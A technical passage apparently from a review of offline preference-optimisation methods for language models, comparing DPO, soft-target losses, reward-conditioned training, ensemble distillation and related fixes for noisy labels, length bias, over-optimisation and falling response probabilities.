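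The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. The policies always chose the most probable next token, so only the peak of the distribution mattered. In a toy problem with 100 actions, cross-entropy left the policy's peak in a low-reward region because the starting data had a peak there. But leaving the peak there is correct under the RLHF objective when the KL penalty is strong. A smaller β or a sharper target would have moved it.

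The soft labels in these experiments were not temperature-scaled, which is equivalent to τ = 1. With a label of 0.8, cross-entropy is lowest at a margin of only 1.4, while DPO and geometric averaging keep increasing the margin. Kim and colleagues tuned the scale of their soft targets and got results as good as DPO's or better. The soft labels' worse results here are therefore strong evidence against using unsharpened soft targets without tuning, but weaker evidence against cross-entropy itself.

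### Putting the score in the prompt

Zhang, Liu and colleagues keep hard labels and make the score part of the policy's input. The policy receives a goal score g along with the prompt, and the best response is the one whose score is closest to it:

R(x, y, g) = −(g − r(x, y))².

Each pair becomes two training examples. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.2, the first response is preferred when the goal is 2.0, and the second is preferred when the goal is 1.2. The doubled dataset works with any direct method, such as DPO. After training, a developer sets a high score as the goal.

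This addresses both harms described earlier. A good response that narrowly lost is preferred when the goal is its own score, and a poor response that beat a terrible one is preferred only when the goal is a poor score. For a near tie, the two goals are almost identical but have opposite labels, so a network that can barely distinguish them will learn almost no preference.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the optimal policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the doubled dataset. The optimal margins under DPO are still infinite, and they have opposite signs for the two goals.

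### Targets for single responses

Losses on the margin can let both responses become less likely, so a pointwise loss gives each response its own target. From the closed-form solution, the target is

log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y)/(τβ) − log Z(x).

The difficulty is that Z(x) no longer cancels.

Li, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Alignment Optimization*, use an explicit reward model to set exact target probabilities and train the policy towards them offline. They handle Z(x) through "prefix consistency", a relation between the normalising terms of prompts that begin with the same text. This relation exists because a prompt plus a partial response is itself a longer prompt. The ratio of the two prompts' Z values is the factor by which the optimal policy changes the probability of that partial response. Li and colleagues report that their method stops preferred responses from becoming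 less likely and outperforms existing direct methods on several base models.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) avoids the problem by changing the reward. It replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the reward model's scale, so with τ = 1, Z is always β(exp(1/β) − 1). However, a developer has to score several responses from the reference model to estimate each quantile.

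With β = 0.1, log Z is 7.7. A response at the 90th percentile has a target log-ratio of 9 − 7.7 = 1.3, so it should become 3.7 times as likely. One at the 70th percentile has a target of −0.7, so its probability should halve, even if it was the preferred response in its pair. A drop in a preferred response's probability therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training failed.

### The losses side by side

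The last column compares each loss's pull on a near tie (Δr = 0.1) with its pull on a clear win (Δr = 3.0) at the start of training, with τ = 1.

| Method | Target | Loss | Optimal margin | Behaviour on near ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Hard label | −log σ(m) | Infinite | Same pull as a clear win |
| Soft-target cross-entropy | Probability q | −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) | Δr/τ | 1/18 of the pull, then stops |
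| Squared error | Scaled gap | (m − Δr/τ)² | Δr/τ | 1/30 of the pull, then stops |
| REBEL | Gap, measured from the previous policy | (mₜ − Δr)² | Δr in each round | 1/30 of the pull, then stops |
| IPO | Constant | (m − 1)² | 1 | Same pull as a clear win |
| InfoNCA | Softmax over K scores | −Σ q_k log p_k | Δr/τ for every pair | Nearly equal targets for similar scores |
| EXO | Probability q | KL(p ‖ q) | Δr/τ | 1/30 of the pull, then stops |
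| Offset equal to the gap | Margin of at least Δr | −log σ(m − Δr) | Infinite | About half the pull |
| Logarithmic offset | Margin of at least log Δr | −log σ(m − log Δr) | Infinite | 1/8 of the pull |
| Geometric averaging | Hard label, weighted by confidence | −log σ((2q − 1)m) | Infinite, except for exact ties | 1/18 of the pull, but fades slowly |
| Reward-conditioned DPO | Hard label for each goal score | −log σ(m) for each goal's winner | Infinite, with opposite signs for the two goals | Opposite labels nearly cancel |
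| Pointwise methods | Each response's own probability | Depends on the method | Finite | Similar changes to both responses |

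## What can still go wrong?

Soft-target training passes the reward model's mistakes on to the policy. Suppose that the first response in a pair is better, but the reward model scores it 0.8 points below the second. Training then makes the worse response more likely relative to the better one, and sharpening strengthens the error:

| τ | Target for the better response | Initial pull | Optimal log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 |
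|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.310 | −0.190 | −8 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.168 | −0.332 | −16 nats |
| 0.25 | 0.039 | −0.461 | −32 nats |

When the reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order, the temperature τ only changes how firmly the policy learns the mistake. Soft targets limit the damage when the two scores are close, but give little protection when the worse response scores much higher. For example, if the better response scores 3 points lower, its target preference probability is only 0.047 at τ = 1.

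### Random and systematic errors

The harm also depends on whether the reward model makes the same error on similar pairs. Suppose there are 100 similar pairs, each with two equally good responses, one longer than the other. If the reward model's errors are random, say +0.8 or −0.8 with equal chances, each target for the longer response is 0.69 or 0.31. The targets average 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.02, so the policy learns almost nothing about length. If the reward model instead adds 0.8 points to the longer response every time, all 100 targets are 0.69 and the policy learns to favour length.

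Preference labels can contain both random and systematic errors. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) attributes label noise to cognitive errors and social biases. Errors from misreading a question are mostly random, but a shared bias shifts many labels in the same direction. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports noisy labels in preference data from every annotation source it examined, and treats the noise as dependent on the example. It warns that reward models memorise the wrong patterns.

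### Training on pairs with a length bias

Fisch and colleagues tested how a length bias in the training data affects offline methods. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and relabelled every pair with it, so they knew the correct preference for each. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of cases, where "longer" meant at least 10% more tokens. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the longer summary won 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of the time. Every label still agreed with the oracle, so the bias came entirely from the choice of pairs.

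On each set they trained PaLM 2-XS with six methods:

- DPO;
- IPO;
- distillation, the squared-error method described earlier, using one reward model fitted to the biased set;
- pessimistic DPO, which adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model;
- pessimistic distillation, which adds the same penalty to distillation;
- ensemble distillation, which adds the penalty and uses five reward models instead of one.

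For each biased set, the ensemble had five reward models, each trained on a different subset. The longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the pairs in these subsets, so the models differed in how much they rewarded length. Success was measured by comparing the oracle's average score for a policy's summaries with its average score for the starting model's.

When the longer summary was preferred in half of the training pairs or fewer, all three distillation methods beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble generally did best. These cases were hard because the oracle tended to favor longer summaries and the training pairs didn't. When the longer summary was preferred in 70% or 80% of the pairs, distillation from a single reward model did best and again significantly beat DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO had no advantage over distillation, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gains.

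The single reward model learned from the same skewed pairs as DPO, yet distilling it still worked better, so its advantage can't have come from cleaner data. The ensemble result is closer to a best case, because Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the problem and varied it on purpose. They saw no gain from an ensemble of different checkpoints of one reward model. A developer who doesn't know which bias to look for may end up with five reward models that share it.

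Without an added bias, the differences between methods were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the starting model lost to the ensemble policy 65.8% of the time, to the policy distilled from a single model 65.6% of the time, and to the DPO policy 64.2% of the time. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble policy won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while the single-model policy won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

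### Turning an ensemble into a pessimistic objective

The ensemble method starts from a cautious version of the RLHF objective. Given reward models r₁, …, r_k, it looks for the policy that does best under whichever model rates it worst:

maximise over π the minimum over i of: E_π(rᵢ) − E_ref(rᵢ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E_π is an average over the policy's responses, and E_ref is an average over the reference model's responses. Subtracting E_ref removes any constant offset between the reward models' scores.

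To solve this, Fisch and colleagues swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed rᵢ, the best policy is πᵢ, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(rᵢ/β). Substituting it into the objective cancels most of the terms and leaves β · KL(π_ref ‖ πᵢ). The solution is therefore the πᵢ closest to the reference model by this measure.

The swap is valid only if the set of reward models also contains every weighted average of its members, and a list of five models does not. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0 and 1. Any move away from 0.5 does badly under one of the reward models, so the cautious policy keeps both probabilities at 0.5. The theorem instead selects the policy that is optimal for one of the two reward models. At β = 1, that policy gives a probability of 0.73 to the response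 that reward model scores higher.

The training loss is a relaxed version of the theorem:

L = minimum over i of E[(m − Δrᵢ)²] + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The parameter γ sets the strength of the penalty. In each batch, the policy follows the reward model that its margins already fit best, while the KL term favours reward models that require smaller changes. When the training pairs favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched reward models biased towards long ones. This probably explains the ensemble's success.

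The same construction should work with soft targets if KL(qᵢ ‖ p) replaces the squared error. Raw cross-entropy would be a poor substitute because its minimum is lower for confident targets, so it would tend to favor the most confident reward model.

An ensemble that is too small may have no member close to the true preferences, but adding members doesn't always help. If the members are too varied, every change to the policy will score worse under at least one of them, and the policy will barely move. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) varied the size of a pessimistic ensemble in a toy problem with 20 responses. The policy found the best response at every size, but three members worked best and larger ensembles slowed learning.

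### Errors from rare comparisons

Random errors do the most damage where comparisons are scarce. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once, and C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If C wins, a reward model that fits the data fully scores C infinitely higher than A, so its soft target for that pair is in effect a hard label that favors the wrong response.

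*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from such accidents. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response with little coverage wins a comparison by luck, and the policy learns to produce it. In Type II reward hacking, a good response with little coverage loses by luck, and the policy unlearns it even if the starting model often produced it.

They prove that DPO, IPO and several related methods are vulnerable to both. Their examples have three responses with rewards between 0 and 1. With a probability of at least 10%, the trained policy falls short of the best one by more than 0.15 in the Type I example and by more than 0.1 in the Type II example. Staying close to the starting model does not prevent either. A reward model pretrained on broader data may have been trained on more comparisons of the relevant kind, but that data also covers some areas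 thinly.

Both papers respond by letting the labels change during training. After each update, the label moves a small step λ towards the current prediction:

q ← (1 − λ)q + λp.

Iterative data smoothing applies this rule while training the reward model, where p is the reward model's own preference probability. Rashidinejad and Tian's "dynamic labels" apply it while training the policy, where p is computed from the policy's log-probabilities without a reference model.

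Under this rule, training changes the margin so that p moves towards the label q, at a rate that depends on how often the comparison appears, while q moves towards p at a fixed rate. Suppose a pair starts with q = 1 and p = 0.5. If the margin changes at a tenth of the label's rate for the same difference between q and p, then p and q meet at about 0.51, and the label has almost no effect. If the comparison appears 1,000 times as often, they meet at about 0.97. The model therefore learns from common comparisons but learns little from rare ones.

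When a comparison is rare, iterative data smoothing leaves the reward model close to indifferent between the two responses, whereas dynamic labels leave the policy close to its starting preferences. Zhu and colleagues also prove that their simplified training process has only one resting point, at which the model is indifferent, so training has to stop before reaching it.

To test smoothing on language models, Zhu and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's data with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on the new labels. The test loss began to rise after one or two passes through the data with ordinary training, but kept falling with smoothing. They then trained a small policy with PPO against each kind of reward model. The policy's true reward fell after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the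 smoothed one.

Rashidinejad and Tian combined dynamic labels with POWER, a loss designed to prevent Type I reward hacking. It normalises by response length, drops the reference model and adds a supervised term on the chosen responses. These are length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-3-8B:

| Training pairs | DPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 18.5 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
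| HelpSteer2 prompts, model's own responses | 40.9 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 22.5 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, model's own responses | 44.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

Dynamic labels added 2.0 to 3.6 points in all four settings. The much larger gain over DPO in the first row comes mostly from POWER itself.

Neither method corrects a preference for longer responses. A systematic error like this appears in thousands of pairs, so both methods treat it as well-established evidence. Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to variance in the preference data but acknowledge that bias may also contribute.

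### Over-optimisation in offline training

Over-optimisation is the late fall in quality that Tang and colleagues saw as policies moved away from the reference model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace it to a weakness in how offline losses restrain the policy. Their argument carries over to soft targets. Near m = 0, the cross-entropy loss is approximately

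log 2 − (q − ½)m + m²/8.

The middle term pulls the policy towards the target, and the last term penalises movement away from the reference model. If the responses came from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term would be proportional to the gradient of the KL penalty in RLHF. With stored responses from the reference model, this holds only while the policy stays close to that model. As the policy drifts, the squared term starts to lower the probability of both stored responses and shifts that probability to responses outside the dataset.

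To reduce over-optimisation, Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by π(y₁|x)π(y₂|x) / (π_ref(y₁|x)π_ref(y₂|x)), capped at a maximum. If both responses have become 20 times less likely than under the reference model, the weight is 1/400 and the pair adds very little to the loss. They report that this works, especially when β is small. But the log-probabilities of whole responses often change by several nats, so many weights will be either close to zero or at the cap.

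Other recent evidence is weaker. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give answers that several simulated stakeholders would accept. The share of answers endorsing the user's actions kept falling with further passes. The paper's suggested explanation is that training may have over-optimised an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) combined protections against wrong labels, over-optimisation and long answers, and had the highest length-corrected win rate of the offline methods on clean data. But a version with only the protection against over-optimisation scored 5.5% on clean data and 5.9% with a quarter of the data corrupted. Since corruption did no visible harm, this test probably can't separate the methods well.

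### Both responses can become less likely

The loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios and not on their level. For the running example, with a gap of 0.8, τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal difference is 8 nats. All four of these outcomes reach it and have the same loss, 0.62:

| Change in log π(y₁) | Change in log π(y₂) | Effect on the better response | Anchoring penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
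| +8 | 0 | 3,000 times as likely | 0.08 |
| +4 | −4 | 55 times as likely | 0.04 |
| −2 | −10 | 7 times less likely | 0.13 |
| −20 | −28 | 500 million times less likely | 1.20 |

(The last column belongs to a remedy described below.)

Falling probabilities are common in practice. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report them for DPO. According to the overview in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), they are especially harmful in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct.

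*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) shows when training makes the preferred response, y₁, less likely. Let s₁ and s₂ be the gradients of log π(y₁) and log π(y₂). For a loss on the margin, a small step changes log π(y₁) in proportion to ‖s₁‖² − ⟨s₁, s₂⟩ and log π(y₂) in proportion to ⟨s₁, s₂⟩ − ‖s₂‖², so log π(y₁) falls when ⟨s₁, s₂⟩ exceeds ‖s₁‖². For example, if ‖s₁‖² = 1, ‖s₂‖² = 4 and ⟨s₁, s₂⟩ = 1.5, the changes are proportional to −0.5 and −2.5. The margin grows in proportion to 2, but both responses become less likely. A soft target multiplies both changes by a smaller factor, q − p, than a hard label does. This slows the fall but doesn't reverse it until p exceeds q.

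*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a significant part of the fall in the chosen responses' probability comes from a few outlier tokens, and that a regularisation term aimed at unlikely tokens keeps this probability nearly constant under DPO.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, locate the cause in the loss itself. Their result is easy to derive for a single soft-target pair. Since KL(½ ‖ p) = log(1 + exp(m)) − m/2 − log 2, the loss can be rewritten as

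L = −(q − ½)m + KL(½ ‖ p) + log 2.

Only the first term uses the target. The second is a regulariser that pulls the policy back to the reference model's odds. It needs no label, so it could apply to any two responses, but ordinary training applies it only within the stored pairs. As a result, nothing constrains the probability of those responses relative to the rest of the distribution.

Their method, PRO, restores the missing comparisons without generating new text. It treats all the responses to a prompt that are not in the dataset as one "hyper response", H, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the stored responses. The simplest version of PRO also compares each stored response with H, using a target of 0.5.

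These ties anchor the level. A stored text usually has a tiny probability, so the probability of H stays close to 1 and its log-ratio close to 0. Each tie therefore penalises a stored response for moving far from its own reference probability. The last column of the table shows the sum of the two penalties, KL(½ ‖ p) for each response against H. This sum is 1.20 for collapse and only 0.04 for the balanced outcome. But the ties also shrink the optimal margin, from 0.8 to about 0.52 when the real pair and the two ties have equal weight. PRO has a separate coefficient that controls this trade-off.

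When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's data with β = 0.1, DPO's responses grew much longer during training and its win rate dropped substantially. With PRO, response length and win rate stayed steady. On UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B, the best PRO run on preference pairs scored 20.2% on length-corrected AlpacaEval and 29.0% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. The best DPO run scored 18.4% and 19.2%. These runs used hard labels. A version of PRO for numerical ratings, which is closer to training on reward scores, improved from 45.9 to 49.5 on TruthfulQA when it used four rated responses per prompt instead of two.

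Pessimism also helps. Fisch and colleagues found that the probabilities of both responses fell less with their KL penalty, even though they computed it on samples from the reference model rather than on the preference pairs.

### Preferences that no single score can represent

People's combined preferences can form a cycle, which a reward model can't represent if it gives each response a single score. Suppose that three equally large groups of annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

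Matching these preferences would take a score gap of ln 2, or 0.69, for each comparison. The three gaps around the cycle would add up to 2.08, but gaps between fixed scores around a cycle always add up to zero. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best fit gives every response the same score and every pair a target of 0.5. The decomposition by Guo and colleagues leads to the same result because, averaged over all pairs, the part of the loss that uses preferences depends only on each response's average win rate, which is one half for all three.

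If some pairs are compared more often than others, the fitted scores depend on those frequencies, so collecting a different mixture of pairs from the same people would produce a different ranking. Suppose that A is compared with B ten times as often as either is compared with C. The best-fitting scores then rank A first, C second and B last. They give C a 0.57 probability of beating B, although two thirds of annotators prefer B to C.

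Disagreement among annotators causes problems even without a cycle. If 60% of annotators prefer a short answer 95% of the time, and the other 40% prefer a long one just as reliably, the pooled preference for the short answer is 0.59. A mild preference shared by everyone could give the same figure. A policy trained on that target can learn a compromise between the groups, but it can't learn which group a particular user belongs to.

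### What does a target of 0.5 mean?

A target near 0.5 can have at least three causes. The two responses may be equally good, people may disagree sharply about them, or the reward model may lack the information to compare them. In all three cases, the loss pulls the policy's odds between the responses back towards the reference model's.

A target of 0.5 is reasonable for a real tie. If people disagree, it preserves the reference model's existing behavior, which may suit one group much better than the other. If the reward model can't judge the pair, the target can do harm. Suppose a policy has learned from reliable pairs to prefer working code, and gives it a probability of 0.8 over broken code in an unfamiliar programming language. If the reward model can't evaluate code in that language and returns a target of 0.5, training on the pair weakens the policy's correct preference, with a pull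 of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so it would be better to leave the pair out of the training set.

An ensemble can help identify pairs on which the reward models are unreliable. If five models all give gaps close to 0, that suggests a tie. Gaps of −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3 also average about 0, but they suggest that the models' scores for that pair are unreliable. Disagreement between people is harder to detect with an ensemble, because every model may have learned the same even split. Detecting it requires separate labels from several annotators.

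Another option is a reward model that predicts a probability for each possible rating. It could distinguish a response that is certainly average from one that may be excellent or terrible. But *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proves that maximising the preference probability pushes the chosen response's distribution towards the top rating and the rejected one's towards the bottom. A narrow distribution may therefore result from the training objective rather than good evidence. A reward model can also give an unfamiliar pair a large score gap, which produces a target far from 0.5, so confident targets need checking too.
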